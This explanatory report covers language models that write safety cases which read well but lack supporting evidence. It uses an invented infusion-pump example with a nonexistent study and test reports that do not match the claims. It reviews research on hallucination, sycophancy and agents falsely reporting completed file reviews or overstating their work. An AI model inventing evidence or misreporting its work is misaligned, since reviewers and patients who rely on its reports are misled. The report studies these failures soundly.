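# Fluent but unsupported safety arguments from language models, and why reviewers accept them

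## What is a safety argument, and when is it hollow?

A safety case, or safety argument, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is a type of assurance case, a category that also covers properties such as security and reliability. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and medical devices, and since 2024 researchers and companies have been adapting the idea to advanced AI systems.

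Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can draft such a document, but the tests it cites may be irrelevant or may never have taken place. A safety argument is hollow when it is well formed and reads well but its evidence does not support its main claim. Engineers who automate the writing of assurance cases already know this problem. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) describes arguments that are "syntactically valid but semantically unsound or factually misaligned", and attributes them to methods that draw on a model's internal knowledge instead of documents about the product. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) notes that generated arguments can also omit critical links to evidence. Both papers raise these flaws as motivation for their own methods, not as measured rates.

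### Who writes a safety case, and what depends on it

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people. Detailed rules tend to lag behind a fast-moving industry, so under this approach the regulator sets a goal instead, and the company that builds or runs the system has to show how it meets that goal.

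The developer therefore writes the safety case and reviews it first. A certification authority then decides whether to accept it, usually before the system goes into use. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) points out that this arrangement puts reviewers at a disadvantage. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents, and most reviewers know less about the system than its builders do. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes the reviewer's job as understanding the argument as a whole and the reasons why the system is safe, with perhaps a few "deep dives" into particular areas, so many of the cited documents may go unopened.

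For a medical device, the decision is whether the product may go on sale. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has written guidance for manufacturers of infusion pumps, which push fluids into a patient at a controlled rate, called *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014). Under the usual route to market, the maker of a new or modified pump must show that the pump is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The FDA recommends presenting this information as a safety case, and its reviewers compare the argument with reports from pumps already in use.

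Until recently, a good safety case was also evidence that someone understood the system, because writing one required that understanding. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this evidence is becoming weaker, because AI-generated documents can look coherent even when no human understands the system.

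A safety case has never been a perfect sign that a system is safe. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006, a review drew attention to safety cases that had become mere paperwork. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a conclusion. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases, but grant that industries adopt them because they look sensible, not because anyone has conclusively shown that they work.

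### Claims, reasoning steps and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the alarm sounds within 30 seconds". Evidence is a fact about the actual system, usually recorded in a test report, an analysis or a field record. A reasoning step explains why the evidence is enough for the claim, or why several smaller claims together establish a larger one. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, call this step a bridge from what we know or assume to the claim under investigation. Claims, reasoning steps and evidence together form a tree. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, the claims below it are more specific, and the lowest ones are supported by evidence.

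Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a common way to draw the tree. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association, publishes the rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A rectangle, called a goal, holds a claim. A parallelogram, called a strategy, describes a reasoning step. A circle, called a solution, refers to an item of evidence. Other symbols hold context, assumptions and justifications. A solid-headed arrow means "supported by" and a hollow-headed arrow means "in the context of".

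A novice can learn the rules in an afternoon. A goal may rest on other goals, a strategy or a solution. A strategy may lead only to goals, so evidence never attaches to it directly, and the arrows may not form a loop. A goal must be a full sentence and a solution must be a noun phrase. A small hollow diamond under a goal's rectangle means the author has left that claim undeveloped.

The circle in a GSN diagram holds a reference to the evidence, not the evidence itself. This matters for hollow arguments because someone who reads only the diagram sees just the title of a report. SCSC acknowledges that using GSN "does not establish the truth of that argument".

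### Well formed, valid and grounded

An argument is well formed when its diagram follows the rules of the notation. Checking this takes little knowledge of the system, and software can do part of it, for example by finding unsupported claims in the diagram.

An argument is valid when the conclusion follows if the premises hold. SCSC gives the example of inferring that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the vehicle is travelling at 80 miles per hour. The premise may be true, but the conclusion does not follow if the vehicle is on a private road. The shape of a diagram would not reveal this problem, so a reviewer has to know, or think to ask, what kind of road it is.

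A safety argument is grounded when its premises are true of the specific system it describes, such as this pump, running this software and used by these patients. Barrett and colleagues call a similar property "tethering", the demonstration that an argument rests on evidence and fact. Better writing cannot make an argument grounded. Bloomfield and Rushby say that an assurance case sets out why a system is safe but cannot create those reasons, which must come from the system's conception and design.

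An argument can easily have some of these three properties without the others. An engineer's letter may be valid and grounded but break every rule of GSN. A flawless GSN diagram may reason validly from a test that nobody ran. Validity can even be trivial. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The battery won't fail if the battery works correctly", which is hard to dispute but gives no information about the battery. A program that checks the diagram's arrows for loops would miss this circularity if the two halves were in separate boxes and worded differently.

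Specialists disagree about how strict validity should be. SCSC treats safety arguments as generally inductive, meaning that good premises make the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, the steps inside the argument should work as logical proof, which leaves uncertain inferences only at the bottom, where evidence is used to support claims. If "the pump is safe" must follow strictly from "we have dealt with hazards A, B and C", somebody has to write down and defend the further premise that there is no hazard D, which the looser standard lets them leave unstated.

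### Five forms of hollowness

People wrote hollow safety arguments before language models could. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two reviewers mark the faulty reasoning in three real safety cases from that time, and the reviewers found some in each. The paper's examples include precedents for four of the five forms of hollow argument that matter here.

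The simplest kind of hollow safety argument is a claim with no evidence. One of the three cases, for a proposed radioactive waste store in a Swiss clay formation, claimed to have treated uncertainties in a pessimistic or conservative way but gave no evidence of this. Both reviewers considered it the most compelling of the three.

Invented evidence is different because the argument appears to have support, but the author cites a test, document, figure or result that does not exist. Greenwell and colleagues list 33 fallacies, none of which covers this. They left out fallacies of wilful deception because they assumed safety arguments do not contain them, which was reasonable for arguments written by engineers. Machine-written text undermines that assumption because it can cite a plausible but nonexistent report even when nobody intends to deceive. SCSC guidance does tell reviewers to confirm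 that cited evidence exists, but only as the last step, after four steps on the argument itself.

An argument can also be hollow because its evidence, though real, is about something other than the claim. A European safety case for flying aircraft closer together vertically claimed that the design of flight-crew training was valid. Four premises were offered for this claim, but only one was relevant. The others stated that various parts of the training had been specified, which is also true of bad training. The reviewers called this "using the wrong reasons", and it made up 16 of the 29 fallacies they found in that case. SCSC warns of a subtler form, in which an author supports a claim about a new version of some software with tests of the previous version.

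A conclusion may also fail to follow from true premises. A preliminary safety case for European airspace included the argument that if each region is safe, the airspace is safe. Both reviewers objected that aircraft cross borders. Controllers hand them over from one region to the next, and the handovers could go wrong even if every region followed its own rules.

In the last form, the argument omits a hazard. Every statement in it may still be correct, and every cited document may say what the author claims. To address this risk, the FDA recommends a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete. An author using the GSN standard can easily do less, because GSN defines an assumption as a statement that needs no support, and one of the standard's own examples is that all credible hazards have been identified.

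Some of these forms are easier to agree on than others. Reviewers can check whether a cited report exists, but careful readers can disagree about whether a real report supports a claim. In the case about vertical spacing, one reviewer marked 15 fallacies and the other marked 18, and only four were the same. This was partly because one reviewer stopped marking an inference that kept recurring. But each reviewer also marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, and they were not the same two.

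### An invented example: a home infusion pump

The invented fragment below concerns a pump that runs software version 4.2 and delivers medicine to adults at home, with no nurse in the room.

| Label | GSN symbol | Text on the diagram | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal (rectangle) | The pump is acceptably safe for adults to use at home | Supported by S1 |
| S1 | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument over each identified hazard | Supported by G2, G3 and G4 |
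| C1 | Context | Hazard list, issue 3: wrong flow rate, blocked line, programming error | Context for S1 |
| G2 | Goal (rectangle) | The pump keeps within 5% of the programmed rate while it is running | Supported by Sn1 |
| G3 | Goal (rectangle) | The alarm sounds within 30 seconds of a blockage in the line | Supported by Sn2 |
| G4 | Goal (rectangle) | Patients can program the pump correctly at home | Supported by Sn3 and Sn4 |
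| Sn1 | Solution (circle) | Flow accuracy test report TR-114 | |
| Sn2 | Solution (circle) | Blockage alarm test report TR-097 | |
| Sn3 | Solution (circle) | Home-use study of 48 patients, HF-021 | |
| Sn4 | Solution (circle) | Home user survey report US-008 | |

The argument looks like competent work. A program that checked the diagram against GSN's rules would find no errors, because every arrow is permitted, there are no loops, and no hollow diamond marks an unfinished branch. The sub-claims are specific, and two of them include numbers that a laboratory could test. The three hazards are real and also appear in the FDA's tables for infusion pumps. The claim about patients, perhaps the hardest to establish, has two sources, while the others have one each.

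Two biases may make a human reader even more likely to accept a hollow argument. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself, even when other evidence contradicts that output. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and favour evidence for a conclusion one already holds or wants.

Of the four circles, only the one citing TR-114 has sound evidence behind it. Engineers measured the flow rate on version 4.2, and the results support the claim. TR-097 is also a genuine test report, but the engineers ran the test on version 3.8, and the manufacturer has since rewritten the alarm software. HF-021 does not exist, and the study of 48 patients at home that it supposedly reports never took place. US-008 is a real customer survey, but it covers late deliveries and the telephone helpline and contains nothing about programming a pump.

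The hazard list also omits free flow, the uncontrolled running of fluid into the patient. The FDA names a broken valve and a pump placed much higher than the infusion site among its possible causes. At home, a patient might put the pump on a high shelf. G2 does not cover free flow because it concerns the rate while the pump is running normally, and no other box in the diagram mentions it.

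## How can a language model write a convincing argument without evidence?

A language model can invent a detail like HF-021, the home-use study that never took place, without anyone intending to deceive. The model has learned from many safety arguments but from none of this pump's test reports. Its training has favoured guessing over leaving a blank, and the person who requests the argument has usually already decided what it should conclude. Most of the measurements behind this explanation come from factual quizzes, personal advice and software work, so they apply to safety cases only by analogy.

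### Public forms, private facts

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. That text covers the form of safety arguments fairly well. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) point out that online manuals answer the usual quiz questions about the notation. The examples that researchers have asked models to reproduce also come from papers published before the models' training cutoff. A model may therefore produce a tidy argument by repeating a published one. Most published arguments are small academic examples that leave out much of what real certification requires.

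Graydon and Lehman also give an example, now old, of an AI-written overview that outlined a safety case correctly but for the wrong subject. In 2025, a Google search about safety cases for "PES", presumably programmable electronic systems, returned an overview that expanded the letters as "Personal Protective Equipment". It correctly listed claims, evidence and argument as the parts of a safety case, but then gave advice on masks, gloves and full body suits.

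Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* that the critical knowledge about a medical device is in the manufacturer's design documents, verification reports and complaint files, which public training data is unlikely to contain. A model's output may therefore be plausible but only weakly supported by evidence about the actual device. They are especially worried about risk scores, because a model can easily fill in a severity or likelihood rating, and a number in a table looks like the result of an analysis even when nobody recorded the assumptions behind it.

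For the home pump, a language model can learn from public text that a claim about patients usually cites a usability study, that the study's report has a short code, and that a few dozen participants is a believable number. That text contains no information about whether this manufacturer ran such a study.

### Why a guess beats an empty slot

A model that doesn't know what belongs in a slot could leave it blank, so ignorance alone would not produce HF-021. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-developed account of why models often fill the slot instead. It defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood and argues that pretraining would lead to some hallucinations even if every sentence in the training text were true.

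Their proof links writing to the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements and half are plausible errors. Count the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make this gap small.

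The formula can be applied to guessing a stranger's birthday. Ignoring leap years and the option of not answering, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it accepts none of them. It therefore wrongly rejects the true date, which makes up half the test, so its error rate in judging is one half. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate in writing of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. This is consistent with the actual rate, since 364 out of 365 guesses would be wrong.

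Models rarely make spelling or grammar mistakes because both follow patterns that recur constantly, but arbitrary facts have no pattern to learn. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model should hallucinate at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A report number is as arbitrary as a birthday, and an unpublished test result does not appear in the training text at all.

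The layout of a safety case probably adds to the pressure. Finished GSN diagrams have a document title in each evidence circle, so a model is likely to continue the pattern by writing one. The hollow diamond could serve as an "I don't know", but finished diagrams seldom need it. Anthropic tests its Claude models for a similar problem. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes "input hallucinations", which include inventing content from missing inputs. It also reports that the model responded honestly 80% of the time when a question rested on a false premise. An empty evidence slot resembles such a question, because it presupposes that there is evidence to cite.

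After pretraining, developers adjust the model further in a stage called post-training, partly to reduce errors of this kind. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this goal. A typical benchmark, or standard set of test questions, gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore earns 0.01 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

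They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With t at 0.9, the penalty is nine points, and the same 1% guess has an expected score of about −8.9. Students make the same calculation when they know the marking scheme.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They also tested a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The safeguard reduced errors in every model, but it also reduced the number of correct answers. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who chose by accuracy alone would have rejected the safer version. Without the safeguard,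 all four models scored below zero when the question stated a penalty of three or nine points for a wrong answer, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

Newer models have improved, though not on every measure. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a hallucination rate of 2% for GPT-6 Astra and 9.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's page had shown 4.2% and 12.2% earlier the same day, and the company kept changing the figure afterwards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a move towards more guessing. On factual questions answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

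Bluffs also tend to be specific. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would be safer. In a safety case, this specificity may help a false citation get past reviewers, because details such as a report code or a sample of 48 patients look copied from a real document.

### A conclusion fixed in advance

A request for "a safety case showing that the pump is safe at home" already states the conclusion, and the model argues for it largely because it follows instructions. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) considers the same problem in US government agencies that draft regulations with AI. Models will probably follow an explicit or implied instruction to produce "weak but colorable arguments", meaning arguments just plausible enough to put forward. Over a long conversation, they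 may also come to treat the user's premises as established.

The argument in the pump example could have missed free flow because an engineer pasted in a list of three other hazards and the model wrote a competent argument about only those three. Ascher, a lawyer without technical training, notes an exception in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, under a standing instruction to be candid, generally declined to make legal arguments that were objectively wrong.

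A sycophantic model can agree with users without being told to. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) defines sycophancy as a tendency to match a user's stated or implied beliefs, often at the expense of truth. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research on personal advice in which AI systems endorsed people's actions more often than humans did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

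*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) reports the broadest recent measurement, covering 106 models. Parikh gave each model 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take, and allowed only yes-or-no replies. Each decision had two defensible options, and Parikh tested both so that a model's own preference for one option cancelled out. When the user announced a settled choice ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?"), agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

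Many newer models agreed less often when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when the user asked a neutral question. But this resistance depended on the phrasing. Compared with the neutral question, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's models, agreed 28 points less with the "right?" version and 48 points more when the user presented the choice as settled, although both phrasings reveal the same preference. Parikh also examined four openly published training processes and found that post-training increased agreement with a settled choice in all of them.

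The 24 points do not predict how often a model would overstate a pump's safety, because naming a cat has no right answer and a one-word reply is very different from a 500-page document. The comparison matters because a request for a safety case is much more like the settled choice than like a leading "right?". Anthropic reports a related weakness in Mythos 5.1, which followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false more often than other recent Claude models did. This happened when the model judged that the falsehood would do little harm, and it should not judge a false claim about an infusion pump that way.

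Confirmation bias may keep the engineer from challenging the argument. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* mentions an experiment in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

### Agents that report work they did not do

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to open files, run commands and respond to the results. Tools remove some of the causes above. With access to the manufacturer's records, an agent could open TR-097, see that the test used version 3.8, and search for HF-021 and not find it. It could also rerun some of the software tests. But its final report is still generated text and may describe work the agent never did.

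Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured overclaiming with tasks much like reading the evidence for a safety case. In five scenarios, they gave agents built on twelve models a folder of documents or code to review, then compared each final response with the log of what the agent had opened. Together, the files were small enough for the model to take in at once. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the log.

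Even by that lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In these incomplete runs, 52.8% of the final responses stated that the review was complete, 27.5% did not mention the gap, and the rest disclosed it. The researchers had planted defects in the files. The agents missed 32% of them in runs where they touched every file, 58% where they falsely reported a complete review, and 77% where they disclosed a gap, though the disclosure at least gave readers a reason to look again.

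The model had the record of which files the agent had opened when it wrote these false reports, so a lack of access to private facts cannot explain them. Smyth and colleagues suspect that the model's training is the cause. If a grader sees only a convincing summary, a model earns the same reward for appearing to finish the work as for finishing it, and on a long, dull task appearing to finish takes much less effort. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it has a precedent. In 2025 OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful, and it began to reward honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks. Even so, 93.6% of incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading.

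Other studies looked at less artificial work. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 reports from real sessions between software developers and agents. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the session's records or went beyond them.

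Yang and colleagues also found that overstatement was more common than outright invention. Of the 339 false or unsupported claims they sorted, all withdrawn by agents after a user challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real edits and passing tests. In one case an agent submitted a repair and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was genuine, but its result was for the previous version, and the TR-097 citation has the same fault.

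Such reports are much more common in some tasks than in others. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's system card, gives the rate of dishonest code summaries as 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, down from 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But in the file-review tasks of Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 falsely reported a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. They designed the tasks to demand thoroughness because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the rates to all agent work. A safety case with hundreds of supporting documents seems closer to their tasks than to a short coding job.

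Later models may do better. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Those flags were not specific to false reports.

### Is the output "bullshit"?

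In *On Bullshit* (1986), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether the words are true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that "bullshit" describes ChatGPT's output better than "hallucination" does, and that it applies to all of the output, including sentences that happen to be correct. Graydon and Lehman apply the argument to assurance cases. They say that a model reproduces patterns from its training data, and that these patterns are neither principles nor knowledge of where principles apply. They expect it to repeat the faults of the examples it learned from and to struggle with unusual cases. Unusual cases, such as a pump on a high shelf, are often the dangerous ones.

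The theory of pretraining gives this view some support. Next-word prediction rewards text that resembles the training text, whether or not it is true. *Innovation* (2026) makes this explicit for Kalai and Vempala's earlier mathematical model of hallucination, which defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. If that source is Wikipedia, a true statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. But this definition is a simplification made for the proofs, and it does not show that a finished product is indifferent to truth.

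Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not an inherent deficiency of language models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says this is because models "can abstain when uncertain". There is also evidence that models have usable information about their own reliability. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers after pretraining matched how often those answers were right. A developer can build on this by rewarding abstention, and can also train an agent to open a source before citing it.

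The two sides are partly talking about different things. Frankfurt's term fits pretraining well, but it is too strong as a permanent judgment of every system developers build afterwards, since training has clearly changed how often models make things up. The harder question is whether post-training rewards truth or only whatever convinces the grader. Models have written false reports even with the contradicting log available, which suggests that on long and tedious tasks, post-training has often rewarded only what convinces the grader.

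On the Frankfurt view, a confident sentence or a precise report number gives a reviewer no reason to trust a claim until somebody opens the source. The opposing view allows some trust, but only in proportion to how reliable the model has been on similar work with access to the same files. Even then, a reviewer cannot tell from the text which citations are wrong. If 2% of the references were wrong in a safety case that cites 400 documents, there would be eight wrong references that looked the same as the rest.

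On both views, the reviewer needs more than the finished argument. If an agent drafted it, the reviewer can check the agent's log to see which files it opened. Ascher recommends that reviewers also see the prompts, and that users avoid prompts that contain the desired conclusion. For example, "Write a safety case showing that the pump is safe" contains the conclusion that the pump is safe. If the user instead writes "list what our records do and do not establish about home use", the model can answer that nobody has studied patients at home.

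## How often do generated safety analyses and arguments lack support?

The most direct way to find out would be to collect machine-written safety cases from real projects, check every document they cite, and count those that do not exist or do not support the claim. This would require confidential company files and many hours of expert time. Most researchers have instead measured how closely a machine-written safety case resembles a human-written one, or asked experts to rate a generated hazard analysis. One team came closer by giving an agent a company's private files and measuring how much of the evidence in its output came with a source.

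### Likeness to a human-written case

In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang of York University in Toronto tested a language model on Apollo, an open-source self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They chose the component that predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will move.

The researchers first wrote a safety case by hand, using Apollo's public code and scientific papers about it. To find hazards, they listed five functions of the component and put "wrongly" in front of each, as in "wrongly predicts the future position of an obstacle". They combined these malfunctions with driving situations to derive four safety goals, such as preventing collisions at intersections. Two of the researchers then reviewed the draft against nine criteria, including clarity and well-formedness, and gave it an average score of 1.28, where 1 was the best.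 The finished case had 38 elements, five of which were solutions.

They then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write a safety case for the same component. In one version of the experiment, the prompt contained the argument template behind the human-written case, rules for the notation, an example from another system, and material the researchers had produced while writing their own case. In the other version, the model received only a short request. The researchers ran each version five times and compared the output with their own safety case, with these average results:

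| Measure of likeness (1 is the maximum) | With background material | Short request only |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (identical wording) | 0.386 | 0.014 |
| BLEU (shared runs of words) | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Semantic similarity (closeness of meaning, as estimated by software) | 0.82 | 0.212 |

All three rows measure how closely the output matches the researchers' own text, not whether it is true of Apollo. The scores in the middle column are high partly because the model received the template and much of the content. They show that GPT-4o could put the supplied material into the template's slots, but not what it would do if it had no material for a slot. The low scores in the last column are hard to interpret because the model may have written a poor safety case or a reasonable one with a different structure.

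A likeness score can penalise an improvement. The human-written case is based on the assumptions that every obstacle is either a vehicle or a pedestrian and that all obstacles act independently. A generated case that included a deer on the road, or two cars braking one after the other, would differ more from this reference text and score lower. One of the study's research questions was whether a language model could outperform human experts at this task, but a likeness score cannot answer it because a perfect copy of the human-written case gets the highest possible score.

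Conversely, a model earns points for reproducing a weakness in the human-written case, and this problem is more serious for hollow arguments. Odu and colleagues assumed that nobody had detected erroneous behaviour in the component, and they acknowledge as a limitation that Apollo's developers had not reviewed their safety case. In the pump example, a model that copied the reference to HF-021, the home-use study that never took place, would get full marks for that circle. A model that wrote "the alarm sounds within 300 seconds" instead of "within 30 seconds" would lose very few marks, because almost all the words would be the same.

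The template method comes from an earlier and broader paper by the same group, *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024). An assurance case pattern is an argument template with blanks for a particular system's details. The researchers rewrote such patterns as formal rules and had GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo fill in the blanks for several systems. As in the Apollo study, they scored the results by their similarity to human-written cases.

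Two of the authors, both experienced in GSN, also rated the 40 cases from the best-performing set-up by hand for "reasonability". They judged whether each case was useful and coherent, and whether it contained valid elements that the human writers had not thought of. The rating therefore does not penalise improvements. But someone who knows GSN well can recognise a sensible piece of evidence without knowing whether it exists. HF-021 would probably rate well, since a careful engineer would want to cite a study of patients at home.

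### Telling machine-written cases from human ones

Reviewers who cannot easily tell whether an assurance case lacks support might at least want to know whether a machine wrote it. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan trained graph neural networks to label cases as human-written or machine-written. They gathered 46 human-written and 217 machine-written cases from three earlier datasets, including the Toronto group's, and represented each case as boxes connected by arrows. The networks combine the text in each box with the text in the boxes connected to it, then label the whole case.

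The best programs labelled about 70 of the 72 test cases correctly. The paper summarises performance as an F1 score of about 0.94, and its four main graph models scored between 0.96 and 0.98. F1 combines the share of machine-written cases that a program catches with the share of its "machine" labels that are right, and a perfect score is 1. These scores are less impressive than they look, because 61 of the 72 test cases were machine-written and a program that always answered "machine" would have scored about 0.92.

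The programs may also have learned to recognise one project's format or vocabulary, rather than anything general about how machines write. Of the 46 human-written cases, 39 came from a single drone project, in which each case covered one requirement. Every machine-written case covered a whole product and used GSN.

The arrows are a further complication because the earlier datasets recorded only the text of the boxes for machine-written cases, so Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o add the arrows afterwards. They report that machine-written cases had different linking patterns from human ones, but acknowledge that the programs may have detected traces of the prompt that produced the arrows. They also found that the text in the boxes influenced the labels more than the arrows did.

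They also compared machine-written cases with human-written cases for the same systems, and concluded that GPT-4o captured content more reliably than structure. The arrows did agree poorly, with an F1 of 0.50 for the cases made from patterns and 0.18 for the other dataset. For content, the paper reports that 75% of the human-written boxes in the pattern dataset, and 99% in the other, had a machine-written counterpart. This evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the method pairs boxes without requiring any minimum similarity. The percentages mainly reflect whether the machine-written case had enough boxes to pair with the human-written ones. The average similarity between texts was only about 0.1 in the pattern dataset and 0.04 in the other.

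Even a perfect detector would not measure whether an argument is sound. People can write unsound arguments, as the three real safety cases in Greenwell and colleagues' paper showed, and a machine can write a sound one. Suppose the pump's manufacturer repeated the alarm test on version 4.2, carried out a real home study with 48 patients and filed the report as HF-021. The diagram could stay almost the same, and a detector would give it the same label as before. Ikhwantri and Marijan present their programs as a way to flag documents for closer inspection, not to assess their quality.

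### Errors in generated hazard analyses

Faults in a hazard list carry over into the safety argument based on it, and researchers have studied machine-written hazard analyses much more than machine-written safety cases. Of the 90 papers on language models in safety engineering that Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed, 76 dealt with hazards, failures or other kinds of safety analysis, and 14 with assurance cases and reasons to doubt them. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) brings together several of the measurements, and the figures below are taken from it.

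The oldest figure here is from Diemert and Weber, who found in 2023 that 64% of a language model's responses in a hazard analysis contained useful information. That is a low standard, since a response with one helpful idea and several mistakes can meet it. The standard suits brainstorming, where an engineer can keep the good idea and ignore the rest.

Charalampidou and colleagues (2024) applied a stricter test to ChatGPT-4's use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). An engineer using STPA looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would cause harm if given at the wrong time or not given when needed. For example, an infusion pump might keep delivering medicine after a nurse has pressed stop. An expert needed to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 generated.

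The lowest figures come from Qi and colleagues (2025), who tested four leading models on hazard and operability (HAZOP) studies, a method developed for chemical plants. Engineers apply guide words such as "more", "less" or "no" to each flow or pressure in a design, then work out what could cause the deviation and what would follow. Between 19% and 37% of the scenarios the models wrote were semantically valid.

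These numbers describe models from 2023 to early 2025 and are best treated as historical. They cannot be averaged or read as a trend, even though the percentages fall from one year to the next, because the studies used different methods and models. For example, a response that Diemert and Weber would have counted as useful might have failed a test of whether the entire scenario was valid.

A more important reason the three figures do not give a rate of hollow arguments is that they are shares of what the model wrote, so they do not count what it left out. An invalid scenario wastes an engineer's time, but it usually adds a danger that is not there, while a missing hazard makes the system look safer than it is. The pump's hazard list would score 100% for validity, since a wrong flow rate, a blocked line and a programming error are all real hazards, but the list is dangerous because it omits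 free flow.

Omissions are hard to count. According to *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025), the only way to check for them is still to compare the model's output with the source material by hand. This catches a hazard that the model dropped, but not one that the source material also lacks. Siddique points out that nobody can verify before a system goes into use that an analysis has found every way the system could cause harm, and that some failures come to light only through accidents years later. In their review, Gangopadhyay and colleagues list missed rare hazards among the recurring problems that studies report, along with generic entries, duplicates and weak proposals for controlling risk.

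Experts also disagree about what counts as correct. Siddique gives the example of a humanoid robot that moves its arm unexpectedly. The severity is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a clinic where patients have limited mobility, and critical in the home of an elderly person with dementia, who may not respond to a warning. A model that rates the severity without knowing where the robot will work could be right or wrong by accident.

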